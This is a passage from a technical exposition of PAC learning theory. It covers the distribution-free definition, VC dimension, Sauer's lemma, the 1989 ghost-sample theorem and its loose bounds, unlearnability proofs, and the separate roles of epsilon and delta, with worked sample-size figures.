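A proof that needs an exact strip covers only measures without jumps of this kind, so it does not show that the class is distribution-free learnable. Using two versions of the strip, as in steps 1 and 2 above, repairs the proof. The strip with its inner edge has measure at least ε/4, so the sample is likely to hit it, and the strip without that edge has measure at most ε/4, so it adds little to the hypothesis's error. The 1989 proof defines the strips correctly but does not show that they have these properties. Tassarotti and colleagues found proving them the hardest part of the proof to formalise. They add that the mistake has no lasting consequences, since the textbooks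 later prove the result correctly from general theorems.

### The names

Valiant wrote simply of "learnable" classes. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, wrote of "probably approximately correct identification", shortened to "pac-identification", and called ε the accuracy parameter and δ the confidence parameter. Kearns, in a book revised from his 1989 thesis, gives both "distribution-free" and "probably approximately correct" as names for Valiant's model and prefers the first. He traces the name to the demand for algorithms that perform well against any probability distribution. The examples still come from a distribution, but the guarantee assumes nothing about which one.

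Kearns keeps Valiant's separate distributions for positive and negative examples, but notes that a single distribution over the whole domain gives an equivalent model for polynomial-time learning. Pestov combines the two names in the term "distribution-free PAC learnable". He needs both parts because he defines PAC learnability relative to a family of measures, and the distribution-free case is when that family contains every probability measure on the domain.

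## The same definition written with product measures

The definition in the previous section has a threshold s(ε, δ) and a list of everything the guarantee must cover. We can write the same requirement as a single limit. A learning rule L is distribution-free PAC for a class C if, for every ε in (0, 1),

sup_μ sup_{c ∈ C} μ^n{ σ ∈ X^n : μ(L(σ, c ∩ σ) Δ c) > ε } → 0 as n → ∞,

and C is distribution-free PAC learnable if it has such a rule. Pestov gives this form in both of his 2011 papers, in a setting that he takes mainly from the control theorist Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, whose book on learning theory first appeared in 1997.

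### Reading the formula

In the formula, σ = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the sample, and c ∩ σ is the set of sample points that lie in the target c. Together, σ and c ∩ σ contain the same information as the labelled sample, and L maps them to a hypothesis. The error of that hypothesis is μ(L(σ, c ∩ σ) Δ c). The set in braces contains the samples on which this error exceeds ε, and μ^n gives the probability of drawing one of them.

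The two suprema then run over all targets and all measures. The supremum of a collection of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It equals the largest member if there is one, but it exists even if there isn't. Let F_n(ε) be the value of the whole expression, the worst-case failure probability at sample size n. The formula then reads: for every ε, the worst-case probability of drawing a sample that leads to an error above ε tends to 0 as the sample grows. (This assumes that the bad samples form a measurable set, which Pestov makes part of the definition of a learning rule.)

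We can work out F_n(ε) exactly for the two-point class {{a}, {a, b}} and its rule. As before, the rule can fail at level ε only if the target is {a, b} and β = μ(b) is greater than ε, and it then fails with probability (1 − β)^n. Taking the supremum over all β > ε gives

F_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n.

No measure reaches (1 − ε)^n, because the failure probability is smaller than that for every β above ε and is 0 at β = ε. But β can be above ε and as close to it as we like, so no smaller number is an upper bound.

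| n | F_n(0.1) | F_n(0.05) | F_n(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.599 | 0.904 |
| 59 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.553 |
| 299 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.0495 |

Since this formula is exact, the threshold from the previous section is the rule's sample complexity and not just an upper bound. This threshold, the smallest n with (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, equals ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)), rounded up. For δ = 0.05, it is 29 at ε = 0.1, 59 at ε = 0.05 and 299 at ε = 0.01.

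### Why the two definitions agree

The proof uses the fact that, for fixed n, ε and δ, F_n(ε) ≤ δ if and only if the failure probability is at most δ for every target and every measure. If the supremum F_n(ε) is at most δ, so is every failure probability, since none exceeds the supremum. Conversely, if every failure probability is at most δ, then δ is an upper bound on them, and the supremum is the least upper bound, so F_n(ε) ≤ δ.

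Suppose first that L has a threshold s, and fix ε. For any δ in (0, 1) and every n ≥ s(ε, δ), the failure probability is at most δ for all c and μ, so F_n(ε) ≤ δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, F_n(ε) tends to 0 as n grows.

Now suppose that F_n(ε) tends to 0 for every ε. Given ε and δ, there is a whole number N such that F_n(ε) ≤ δ for all n ≥ N. Let s(ε, δ) be the smallest such N. Then for every n ≥ s(ε, δ), every c and every μ, the failure probability is at most F_n(ε) ≤ δ, so the definition with a threshold holds.

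The one-line form omits δ and s because they are already part of the meaning of "tends to 0". The tolerance δ is how close to 0 the sequence must come, and s(ε, δ) is the point after which it stays that close. Campi and Vidyasagar (2001), in *Learning With Prior Information*, first require a worst-case probability to approach 0 and then use its values to define the sample complexity.

The words "all n ≥ s(ε, δ)" are also needed for F_n(ε) to tend to 0. The odd-and-even rule of the previous section behaves normally on an even number of examples and returns the empty set on an odd number. For even n, F_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n. For odd n, F_n(ε) = 1, because the empty set has error 1 when the target is {a, b}. This sequence gets arbitrarily close to 0 but does not tend to 0. The fixed-size definition of Blumer and colleagues requires only that F_n(ε) be at most δ for some n, so the odd-and-even rule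 satisfies it.

### Strict inequalities and separate limits

Authors differ on whether an error of exactly ε counts as a failure. It does not in the limit above, but Pestov's restatement of the definition with s(ε, δ) requires an error strictly below ε. Duan also counts an error of exactly ε as a failure.

As noted earlier, replacing ε by ε/2 reconciles the two conventions. If G_n(ε) is the worst-case probability of an error of at least ε, then

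F_n(ε) ≤ G_n(ε) ≤ F_n(ε/2).

So F_n tends to 0 at every accuracy if and only if G_n does, although the threshold may change. In the two-point class the threshold stays the same, since G_n(ε) is also (1 − ε)^n, with the worst case at β = ε. Blumer and colleagues use this in one of their proofs, where they start with a measure that makes the error at least ε and then move a little probability from a to b to make the error strictly larger than ε.

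The formula takes a separate limit for each ε because the two-point class would fail if we required F_n(ε) to become small for all ε at the same n. That requirement would amount to setting ε = 0, which the definition excludes. Every column of the table tends to 0, but the numbers in any row approach 1 as ε gets smaller, and the supremum of (1 − ε)^n over ε in (0, 1) is 1 for every n. Campi and Vidyasagar define "PAC to accuracy ε" for a single ε, and an algorithm is PAC if it has this property for every ε.

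### The two occurrences of μ

The measure μ appears twice in the formula. Inside the braces, μ measures a subset of X, and ε bounds the result. Outside the braces, μ^n measures a subset of X^n, and δ bounds the result. These two probabilities are easy to confuse when described in words.

The definition uses the same μ in both places because it assumes that the sample and the test point come from one distribution. Suppose we replaced the inner μ with another measure ν and took the supremum over ν too. In the two-point class, μ could put all its weight on a and ν all its weight on b. The learner would see only a, so its hypothesis would be the same for both targets and wrong at b for one of them. For any rule and any sample size, the error on that target would be 1 with certainty.

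The product measure makes the sample points independent of one another, but the coordinates of a single point may still depend on each other, as height and weight may in the example of medium build. *Higher-arity PAC learning, VC dimension and packing lemma* (2025) describes a different theory, in which each instance is a pair or a longer tuple and the measure on instances is a product such as μ₁ ⊗ μ₂. This makes the coordinates of a single instance independent, which ordinary PAC learning does not assume.

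Writing the guarantee as the measure of one set also suits computer-checked mathematics. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) deals with problems that can have more than two labels, and its proofs are written in the language Lean. The proofs represent a random sample as a point in a product space, using the product measure from Lean's mathematical library.

### Convergence in probability

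For a fixed target and a fixed measure, the error of L on a random sample is a random variable with values between 0 and 1. It converges to 0 in probability if, for every ε, the probability that it exceeds ε tends to 0. Pestov's Portuguese textbook, *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019), introduces PAC learning of a single concept under a single measure this way. Distribution-free learnability also requires the convergence to be uniform over all targets and measures.

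As we saw in the previous section, the error of the memorising rule for finite sets of whole numbers tends to 0 under each μ, but no single sample size is large enough for every μ. Uniformity is therefore a stronger requirement than convergence under each μ. To find a sample size for a given μ, choose k numbers with total probability greater than 1 − ε, and let p be the probability of the least likely of them. A sample of size n misses at least one of the k numbers with probability at most k(1 − p)^n, which is at most δ when n ≥ (1/p) ln(k/δ). On every other sample the rule has memorised the labels of all k numbers, so its error is below ε.

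This bound, from the same textbook, depends on μ through k and p. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the numbers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then k = 4 and p = 1/16, and 71 examples are enough. If μ is uniform on 1,000 numbers, then k = 901 and p = 1/1,000, and the bound rises to 9,800. For every n and every ε in (0, 1), if μ is uniform on a large enough target, n examples include less than a fraction 1 − ε of its members, so F_n(ε) = 1.

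Kulkarni and Vidyasagar (1997), in *Learning decision rules for pattern classification under a family of probability measures*, equate learnability with "uniformly consistent estimation", the statistical term for the uniform property. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow, whereas a learning rule is called consistent if its hypothesis agrees with the sample.

Because the error always lies between 0 and 1, we can also state the definition in terms of its average over samples. Let A_n be the supremum of this average over all c and μ. Then for every ε,

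ε F_n(ε) ≤ A_n ≤ ε + F_n(ε).

The left-hand inequality holds because samples with error above ε contribute at least εq to the average if their total probability is q. The right-hand inequality holds because the error is at most 1 on those samples and at most ε on the rest. If A_n tends to 0, so does F_n(ε) for every ε. Conversely, if F_n(ε) tends to 0 for every ε, then A_n eventually falls below 2ε for every ε, so it tends to 0. In the two-point class, the average error is β(1 − β)^n, which is largest at β = 1/(n + 1). With 59 examples, A_n is about 0.0062.

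In the PAC definition, the supremum over targets must stay outside the average over samples, so each target may have its own set of bad samples. *Elementos* also gives a more concise version of the distribution-free definition, with the supremum over C inside the average. That version is stricter because a typical sample must work for every target at once.

Suppose the class consists of all one-point subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. The rule returns the empty set if the sample has no positive example. If the sample has a positive example, the rule returns the set containing only that point, unless the first example is positive and all the others are negative, in which case it returns the whole interval.

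If the target is {x} and μ(x) = p, the exception occurs with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is at most 1/n for every p. Otherwise the rule can fail only if p > ε and the sample misses x, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n. So F_n(ε) ≤ 1/n + (1 − ε)^n, and the rule is PAC. But under the uniform distribution, the points of a sample are almost surely distinct, so the target {x₁} triggers the exception and gives error 1. Almost every sample is therefore bad for some target, so if the supremum over targets is taken inside the average over samples, the average is 1 for every n.

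### Why the draws must be independent

The supremum covers every measure μ on X, but only the product measures μ^n on X^n. This raises the question of whether a distribution-free theory should allow every measure on X^n, so that the examples could depend on one another in any way.

Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, rules this out with an extreme case described earlier, a source that draws one point from μ and then repeats it. In the two-point class, with probability 1 − β, the sample contains only a. Our rule then has error β if the target is {a, b}, so its worst-case failure probability is the supremum of 1 − β over β > ε, which is 1 − ε for every n, the same as F_1(ε).

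No other rule does better in the limit. Let β = 1/2. With probability 1/2 the sample contains only a, so the rule must return the same hypothesis for both targets. That hypothesis is wrong at b for one of them, so its error is at least 1/2. At ε = 0.4, the worst-case failure probability is at least 1/2 for every rule and every n. Pestov concludes that no nontrivial class is learnable from such a source.

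Learning does not require complete independence. Pestov notes that researchers have extended the usual results to some sequences in which the dependence between distant draws dies away. In the repeating source, the dependence never weakens. This source is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the draws does not change their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if we first chose a measure θ at random and then drew all the points independently from θ. For the repeating source, θ puts all its weight on a single point.

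Pestov's remedy, "predictive PAC" learning, redefines error as the probability of misclassifying the next point of the same sequence, given the points already seen. In the two-point example, once the repeating source has produced a, the learner will only ever see a. It never finds out whether b belongs to the target, but it won't misclassify any later point.

Pestov proved that, under a mild measurability condition, every distribution-free PAC learnable class is also predictively PAC learnable from exchangeable data. The proof applies the ordinary guarantee to θ. With a large enough sample, whatever θ is, the error under θ exceeds ε/2 with probability at most δ′. The learner does not know θ, so the predictive error is the average of the error under θ, given the sample. This average can exceed ε only if, given the sample, the error under θ exceeds ε/2 with probability greater than ε/2. Such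 samples have total probability at most 2δ′/ε, so δ′ = δε/2 is small enough.

This requires a larger sample. For ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs the ordinary guarantee at ε/2 = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.00125. In the two-point class, the formula for F_n then gives a threshold of 265 examples, compared with 59 for independent draws.

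## 1989: how a class is proved learnable or unlearnable

The proof that rectangles are learnable depends on a rectangle's four sides, so it doesn't work for circles or half-planes. In a 1989 paper, Blumer and colleagues gave two arguments that work for many classes. The first applies to finite classes and uses the number of concepts in the class. The second uses the VC dimension, which can be finite even when the class is infinite. They also proved that no rule can learn a class whose VC dimension is infinite.

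### Counting the concepts

If C is finite, every consistent rule that returns members of C is distribution-free PAC, and (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples are enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found this bound in 1963 by the same argument. A concept with error greater than ε is consistent with n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). C contains at most |C| such concepts, so the probability that any of them is consistent with all n examples is at most |C| e^(−εn), which is at most δ at the stated sample size. If none of them is, a consistent rule must return a concept with error at most ε.

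For a class of 1,000 concepts with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × ln 20,000, or about 99.03, so 100 examples are enough. For a million concepts, 169 are enough. The bound holds however the rule chooses among the surviving concepts, because it limits the probability that any bad concept survives.

Counting also improves on Valiant's bound for conjunctions. There are 59,049 conjunctions over ten attributes, so at ε = δ = 0.01 the counting bound is 1,560 examples, compared with 4,921 from the urn argument. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, but the counting bound still applies because μ may put all its weight on positive examples.

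An infinite class can have infinitely many bad concepts, and adding up their probabilities then gives no bound at all.

### Shattering

Even an infinite concept class C picks out only finitely many subsets of a finite set S, namely the sets c ∩ S for concepts c in C. C shatters S if it picks out every subset of S. The VC dimension of C is the size of the largest finite set that C shatters, and it is infinite if C shatters arbitrarily large finite sets.

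To prove that the VC dimension is at least d, we need only one shattered set of d points. To prove that it is at most d, we have to show that C shatters no set of d + 1 points, which is usually harder. Here are three cases:

- **Intervals on the real line: 2.** Intervals can pick out neither, either or both of two points. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.
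- **Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes: 4.** Rectangles shatter the midpoints of the four sides of a square. Given any five points, choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest one. A rectangle that contains these also contains all the others, so it cannot leave out a fifth point.
- **Half-planes: 3.** Half-planes shatter any three points that do not lie on a line. Given four points, suppose first that one lies in the triangle formed by the other three. Any half-plane that contains those three contains it too. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no half-plane contains one diagonal pair while leaving out the other, because the diagonals cross.

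In k dimensions, the VC dimension is 2k for boxes and k + 1 for both half-spaces and balls, so circles in the plane have VC dimension 3. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* gives 2k + 1 for convex polygons with k sides. Rectangles at any angle are convex polygons with four sides, so their class has VC dimension at most 9.

A finite class C needs at least 2^d concepts to shatter d points, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ |C|. The class {{a}, {a, b}} has VC dimension 1 because it shatters {b} but not {a, b}, since both concepts contain a.

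### Sauer's lemma

Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently, bounds the growth function m(r) (the most subsets that C can pick out from r points) for a class of VC dimension d:

m(r) ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, d),

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. Intervals have d = 2, so they pick out at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 subsets of 20 points, out of 1,048,576.

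The proof removes one point at a time, starting with a point x from a set of r points. For each subset T that C picks out from the other r − 1 points, C picks out T, T together with x, or both from the full set. The number of subsets C picks out from the full set is therefore the number of T's plus the number of T's for which C picks out both.

By induction, the number of T's is at most the bound for r − 1 points and dimension d. If the double T's shatter a set, then C shatters that set with x added, so the double T's have dimension at most d − 1. By induction again, their number is at most the bound for r − 1 points and dimension d − 1. The two bounds add up to the bound for r points and dimension d, because the binomial coefficients satisfy C(r − 1, i) + C(r − 1, i − 1) = C(r, i).

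For example, take intervals and three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃, and set x₃ aside. Intervals pick out all four subsets of {x₁, x₂}. The empty set, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂} are double, since intervals can pick out each of them with or without x₃. The subset {x₁} is not, because no interval contains x₁ and x₃ without x₂. Intervals therefore pick out 4 + 3 = 7 subsets of the three points, which equals the lemma's bound, 1 + 3 + 3.

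When r ≥ d ≥ 1, the sum in the lemma is at most (er/d)^d. For fixed d, this is a polynomial in r.

### The 1989 theorem

Blumer and colleagues proved that if C has finite VC dimension d ≥ 1 and meets a mild regularity condition, then every consistent rule that returns members of C is distribution-free PAC, with the threshold

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ), rounded up.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,686 examples for half-planes and circles. For rectangles at any angle, taking d = 9 gives 5,057. The theorem holds however the rule finds its hypothesis, so any method that finds a line separating the positive from the negative examples has the same guarantee.

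The hypotheses must come from C or from another class of finite VC dimension, whose dimension then replaces d in the formula. The memorising rule is consistent, but its hypotheses can be any finite sets of points. The class of all such sets shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

A weaker version of the theorem already follows from the 1971 uniform law. The proof applies the law to the error regions h Δ c, for all h in C. A consistent hypothesis has observed error 0, so its true error is at most ε if every observed error is within ε of the true one. The error regions pick out as many subsets of any finite set as C does, because taking the symmetric difference with c turns different subsets into different subsets. They therefore have the same growth function as C, and the law's bound of 4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8) applies.

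But for rectangles at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 36,800 examples. The uniform law bounds every gap between observed and true frequencies, but a consistent rule can have a large error only if the sample misses a large error region. The 1989 proof bounds only the probability of that event.

### The ghost sample

Fix c and μ, and let A be the event that the sample misses some error region of measure greater than ε. If A does not happen, every consistent hypothesis in C has error at most ε. So it is enough to show that A has probability at most δ.

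The proof introduces a "ghost sample" of n further independent points from μ. The learner never sees these points, and the proof uses them only to detect large error regions. Counting the subsets that C picks out from the original sample is not enough, because all consistent hypotheses pick out the same subset, yet their errors may be very different.

Suppose that A happens, and let r be an error region that the sample missed, with measure p > ε. The number of ghost points in r has mean pn and variance at most pn. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is at most half its mean with probability at most 4/(pn). This is less than 1/2 if n ≥ 8/ε, and the theorem's threshold is always larger than 8/ε. So at least half the time, the ghost sample has at least εn/2 points in r. (Kearns and Vazirani's chapter cites Markov's inequality for this step, but that inequality is too weak.)

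Let B be the event that some error region contains no point of the sample and at least εn/2 points of the ghost sample. We have just shown that the probability of A is at most twice that of B. Unlike A, B depends only on which of the 2n points each region contains, and not on the measure of any region.

Next, we swap points between the two samples. As in the 1971 proof, we fix all 2n points and divide them at random into two halves, here the sample and the ghost sample. Choose one subset that an error region picks out from the 2n points, containing k ≥ εn/2 points. Colour these points red. This subset can cause B only if every red point lands in the ghost sample, which has probability

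n/(2n) × (n − 1)/(2n − 1) × …, with k factors.

Each factor is at most 1/2, so the product is at most 2^(−k), which is at most 2^(−εn/2). With ten points, three of them red, the exact probability is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, and the bound 2^(−k) is 1/8.

It remains to count the subsets. There are at most m(2n) of them, so B has probability at most m(2n) 2^(−εn/2). This is true whichever 2n points we draw, so it is true for every μ. With Sauer's lemma,

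μ^n(A) ≤ 2 m(2n) 2^(−εn/2) ≤ 2 (2en/d)^d 2^(−εn/2).

The right-hand side contains neither c nor μ. It tends to 0 as n grows, so C is learnable.

To find a threshold, take logarithms. The bound is at most δ if

εn/2 ≥ d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ).

The inequality holds if each term on the right is at most εn/4. The term with δ meets this condition exactly when n ≥ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ). Substitution shows that the other term meets it when n ≥ (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). The theorem's threshold is the larger of these two bounds.

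### Why the general bound is loose

For rectangles, with d = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives 2,248 examples, and the direct argument with four strips gives 176. Part of the difference comes from the last step of the proof, which loosens the bound to get a simpler formula. If we instead solve 2 m(2n) 2^(−εn/2) ≤ δ numerically for n, using Sauer's sum for m(2n), we find that 877 examples are enough.

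Other authors have reduced the number by changing the algebra or the proof. In *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, Blum and Sharma (2025) simplify a similar inequality to (8/ε)(d ln(16/ε) + ln(2/δ)). In *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989) let the ghost sample be larger than the real one and choose its size to get the best result.

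| Argument | Examples for rectangles |
|---|---|
| Four strips | 176 |
| Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 533 |
| Ghost-sample inequality, solved numerically | 877 |
| Blum and Sharma | 1,920 |
| Formula in the 1989 theorem | 2,248 |
| Uniform law of 1971 | about 36,800 |

The gap between 176 and 877 has other causes. One is that the proof adds up the probabilities for all m(2n) subsets, as if the events never occurred together. But two nearly identical rectangles have nearly the same error region, so a sample that misses one region will usually miss the other.

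The theorem also covers every consistent rule, including one that returns a rectangle as large as the negative examples allow. The strip argument covers only the rule that returns the smallest rectangle. Auer and Ortner (2007), in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, found classes for which some consistent rules need on the order of (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples. Any bound that covers all consistent rules must therefore include the extra factor log(1/ε), though a better rule may avoid it.

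The difference is large even for the simplest classes. *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems with Unit VC Dimension* (Goldberg, 1996) showed that for every nontrivial class of VC dimension 1, the best rule needs the same number of examples as for the two-point class. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that number is 29, whereas the 1989 formula gives 562.

For a small finite class, counting gives a much better bound than the VC dimension. A class of 1,000 concepts has VC dimension at most 9, for which the theorem requires 5,057 examples, while counting requires 100. For very large finite classes, the VC dimension can give the better bound. Blumer and colleagues consider half-spaces restricted to points with k yes-or-no attributes. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) such concepts, but their VC dimension is at most k + 1. With 1,000 attributes and the same ε and δ, counting requires at least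 3.4 million examples and the theorem about 562,000.

### Proving that a class is unlearnable

Suppose that C shatters a set S of 2n points, and let μ be uniform on S. For each subset of S, choose one concept in C that picks it out, and then choose the target at random from these 2^(2n) concepts. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each point in S. Sutherland gives the rest of the argument in this form:

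1. A sample of n examples contains at most half of the points in S, so a test point is unseen with probability at least 1/2.
2. The label of an unseen point is a coin toss, independent of everything the rule has seen. The hypothesis is therefore wrong there with probability 1/2.
3. The average error over all targets and samples is then at least 1/4, so there is at least one target for which the average error over samples is at least 1/4.
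4. For this target, let q be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 on those samples and at most 1/8 on the rest, so 1/4 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8. This gives q ≥ 1/7.

The smallest case has n = 1 and S = {a, b}. One example reveals the label of one point, and the rule has to guess the label of the other. If it copies the label it has seen, its average error is exactly 1/4.

If the VC dimension of C is infinite, C shatters a set of 2n points for every n, so F_n(1/8) ≥ 1/7 for every n. No sample size is large enough for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1, for example, so C is not learnable.

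A larger shattered set gives a stronger result. If S has N points, the rule has to guess at least N − n labels. When N is much larger than n, it almost certainly gets close to half of S wrong, by the law of large numbers. So for any ε below 1/2, if S is large enough, there are targets for which the failure probability is as close to 1 as we like. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, so F_n(ε) = 1 for every n and every ε < 1/2.

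The proof applies to rules with any running time and any choice of hypotheses, and Sutherland's version also covers rules that make random choices. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes a version of the argument from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook in the proof checker Isabelle. The theorem is called "no free lunch" because every rule fails on some distribution.

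To prove that a class is unlearnable, then, it is enough to find a shattered set of every size. Let C consist of all finite unions of intervals on the real line. Take any 2n points and any subset of them, and put a very short interval around each point in the subset. The union of these intervals is in C and contains none of the other points, so C shatters every finite set of points and is not learnable. Convex polygons are not learnable either. If the points lie on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the chosen points leaves out all the others. (For fewer than three points, a thin polygon works.)

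Limiting the number of intervals makes the class learnable. Unions of at most k intervals have VC dimension 2k. They shatter any 2k points, because every subset of those points forms at most k runs of consecutive points. They cannot shatter 2k + 1 points, because picking out every other point, starting with the first, takes k + 1 intervals. For k = 10, the VC dimension is 20, and by the theorem 11,236 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The VC dimension grows with k, so no single sample size works for every k.

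### The equivalence

The following three conditions on a class C are equivalent, provided that C meets the regularity condition:

- C is distribution-free PAC learnable.
- C has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for C, at a rate that does not depend on μ.

We have already seen that a class of finite VC dimension is learnable by any consistent rule that returns its members, and that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable. Finite VC dimension also gives uniform convergence, by Sauer's lemma and the 1971 law. If the VC dimension is infinite, let μ be uniform on a shattered set of N points. For any sample of n points, some concept in C contains the sample points and nothing else in the set. Its observed frequency is 1, but its measure is at most n/N, which we can make as small as we like by choosing N large. So uniform convergence fails.

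Sutherland extends the equivalence to agnostic learning, where C may contain no concept that fits the labels perfectly. The natural rule is to return the concept in C with the fewest errors on the sample. If every concept's observed error is within ε of its true error, the returned concept's true error is at most its observed error plus ε. Its observed error is at most that of the best concept in C, and the best concept's observed error is at most its true error plus ε. The returned concept's true error is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best concept. An agnostic learner also succeeds when some concept fits perfectly, so the same classes are learnable in both settings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the whole set of equivalences the "fundamental theorem of statistical learning".

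The ghost-sample proof needs the regularity condition because it assumes that the events A and B have probabilities. Each is a union over all the concepts in C, and a union of uncountably many measurable sets need not be measurable. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, identifies exactly how much regularity this step requires. Rectangles and half-spaces meet the condition. Campos and colleagues point out that the proof of unlearnability doesn't need it. Its measure is concentrated on finitely many points, so every set of samples has a probability.

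## 1988 to 2023: what epsilon and delta each do

If a class meets the conditions of the 1989 theorem, a large enough sample will satisfy any positive ε and δ, but neither can be 0. We saw this for one rule on the two-point class {{a}, {a, b}}, and it is true of every other rule.

### Why neither can be zero

Let L be any learning rule for this class, and let β = μ(b). If the sample contains only a, the labelled sample is the same for both targets, so L returns the same hypothesis for both. The targets disagree at b, so for one of them the hypothesis is wrong at b and has error at least β. If β > ε, this is a failure, and its probability is at least (1 − β)^n. Since β can be as close to ε as we like, every rule has

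F_n(ε) ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

The rule that returns {a} until it sees b labeled 1 has exactly this failure probability, so no rule does better on this class.

The right-hand side is positive for every ε below 1, so δ cannot be 0. Even with ε = 0.99, the learner fails with probability at least 10^(−20) after ten examples.

At ε = 0, any positive β counts as a failure, and (1 − β)^n approaches 1 as β shrinks. So F_n(0) = 1 for every n, and exact learning is impossible.

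The same bound holds for every nontrivial class, because the opponent can put all the probability on a point a where two concepts agree and a point b where they disagree. A randomized rule gains at most a factor of 2 in failure probability, because when the sample misses b, the rule is wrong at b at least half the time for one of the two targets.

Kearns lists accepting approximate answers as one of three ways Valiant's model departs from earlier work. Most models of inductive inference required the learner to converge eventually on a rule equivalent to the target. The two-point rule does converge in this sense. If β is positive, b will almost surely appear at some point, and from then on the rule is exactly right. But for any sample size fixed in advance, β can be so small that b probably won't appear in the sample.

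### Two kinds of bad luck

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the learner has 59 examples. If β = 0.1, the sample misses b with probability 0.002. Such a sample is unrepresentative, since b makes up a tenth of the population but never appears. The confidence parameter δ allows for unlucky samples like this.

If β = 0.01, the sample misses b with probability 0.55, which is more than any small δ allows. The miss does not count as a failure, though, because the resulting error of 0.01 is within the accuracy parameter ε. Missing b counts toward the failure probability, which δ bounds, only if b has probability greater than ε.

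With rectangles, both kinds of bad luck can affect one sample. When heights and weights vary continuously, the smallest rectangle around the positive examples almost always leaves out a thin margin of the target, because no sampled man is exactly at the limits. ε allows for this ordinary shortfall. Much more rarely, a sample contains nobody from one of the four strips, each of measure at least ε/4, and δ bounds the probability of this.

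### One number instead of two

As we saw earlier, definitions with one parameter and with two give the same learnable classes. In terms of F_n, if 1/h is at most the smaller of ε and δ, and n is large enough that F_n(1/h) ≤ 1/h, then

F_n(ε) ≤ F_n(1/h) ≤ 1/h ≤ δ.

We can also drop both parameters and require only that A_n, the largest expected error over all targets and measures, tend to 0. This is equivalent to the definition with ε and δ because A_n ≤ ε + F_n(ε) and F_n(ε) ≤ A_n/ε, as proved earlier.

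David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced a prediction model based on expected error in 1988, and *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (1990) is a later version of the work. The learner sees n labelled points, predicts the label of one more, and is judged only by the probability that the prediction is wrong. Helmbold and Warmuth (1992), in *On Weak Learning*, show that this probability equals the expected error, because the probability of a mistake on a new point is the error of the hypothesis for a fixed sample, and averaging over samples gives the expected error. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, gave conditions under which the same classes are learnable in polynomial time in the prediction model and in several variants of Valiant's model.

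The expected error is often easier to bound than the failure probability, because we can use a leave-one-out argument. We draw n + 1 points and use the last as the test point. The draws are independent and have the same distribution, so each point is equally likely to have come last. The probability of a mistake is therefore the expected fraction of points on which the rule would err if we held them out one at a time.

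The smallest-rectangle rule misclassifies a held-out point only if the point is positive and lies outside the smallest rectangle around the other positive points. Such a point must be the unique leftmost, rightmost, lowest or highest positive point. There are at most four such points, so the expected error is at most 4/(n + 1), whatever μ is. With 79 examples, it is at most 0.05.

A guarantee with two parameters also gives a bound on expected error. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) shows that a rule that meets the guarantee with both parameters set to ε/2 has expected error at most ε. For rectangles, guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.05 this way takes 813 examples by the four-strip bound, about ten times as many as by the leave-one-out argument.

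### Fixing delta

The definition also says "for every ε" and "for every δ", but we can weaken both demands. Harvey (2018), in *Boosting*, calls "for every distribution" the most important of the three clauses. A learner that succeeds with probability 1/2 can raise that probability as high as necessary, and a learner whose error is slightly below 1/2 can usually reduce it as far as necessary.

Suppose that, for every ε, a rule A reaches error at most ε with probability at least 2/3 when it has enough examples. Chan (2021), in *Weak and strong learning*, raises the confidence to 1 − δ as follows:

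1. Run A on (3/2) ln(2/δ) separate samples, rounded up, each large enough for accuracy ε/2.
2. Draw a fresh held-out sample, and count how many of its points each hypothesis misclassifies.
3. Return the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes.

The runs are independent, and each misses accuracy ε/2 with probability at most 1/3. The probability that all R runs miss it is therefore at most (1/3)^R, which is at most δ/2 when R ≥ log₃(2/δ). For δ = 0.001, 7 runs are enough.

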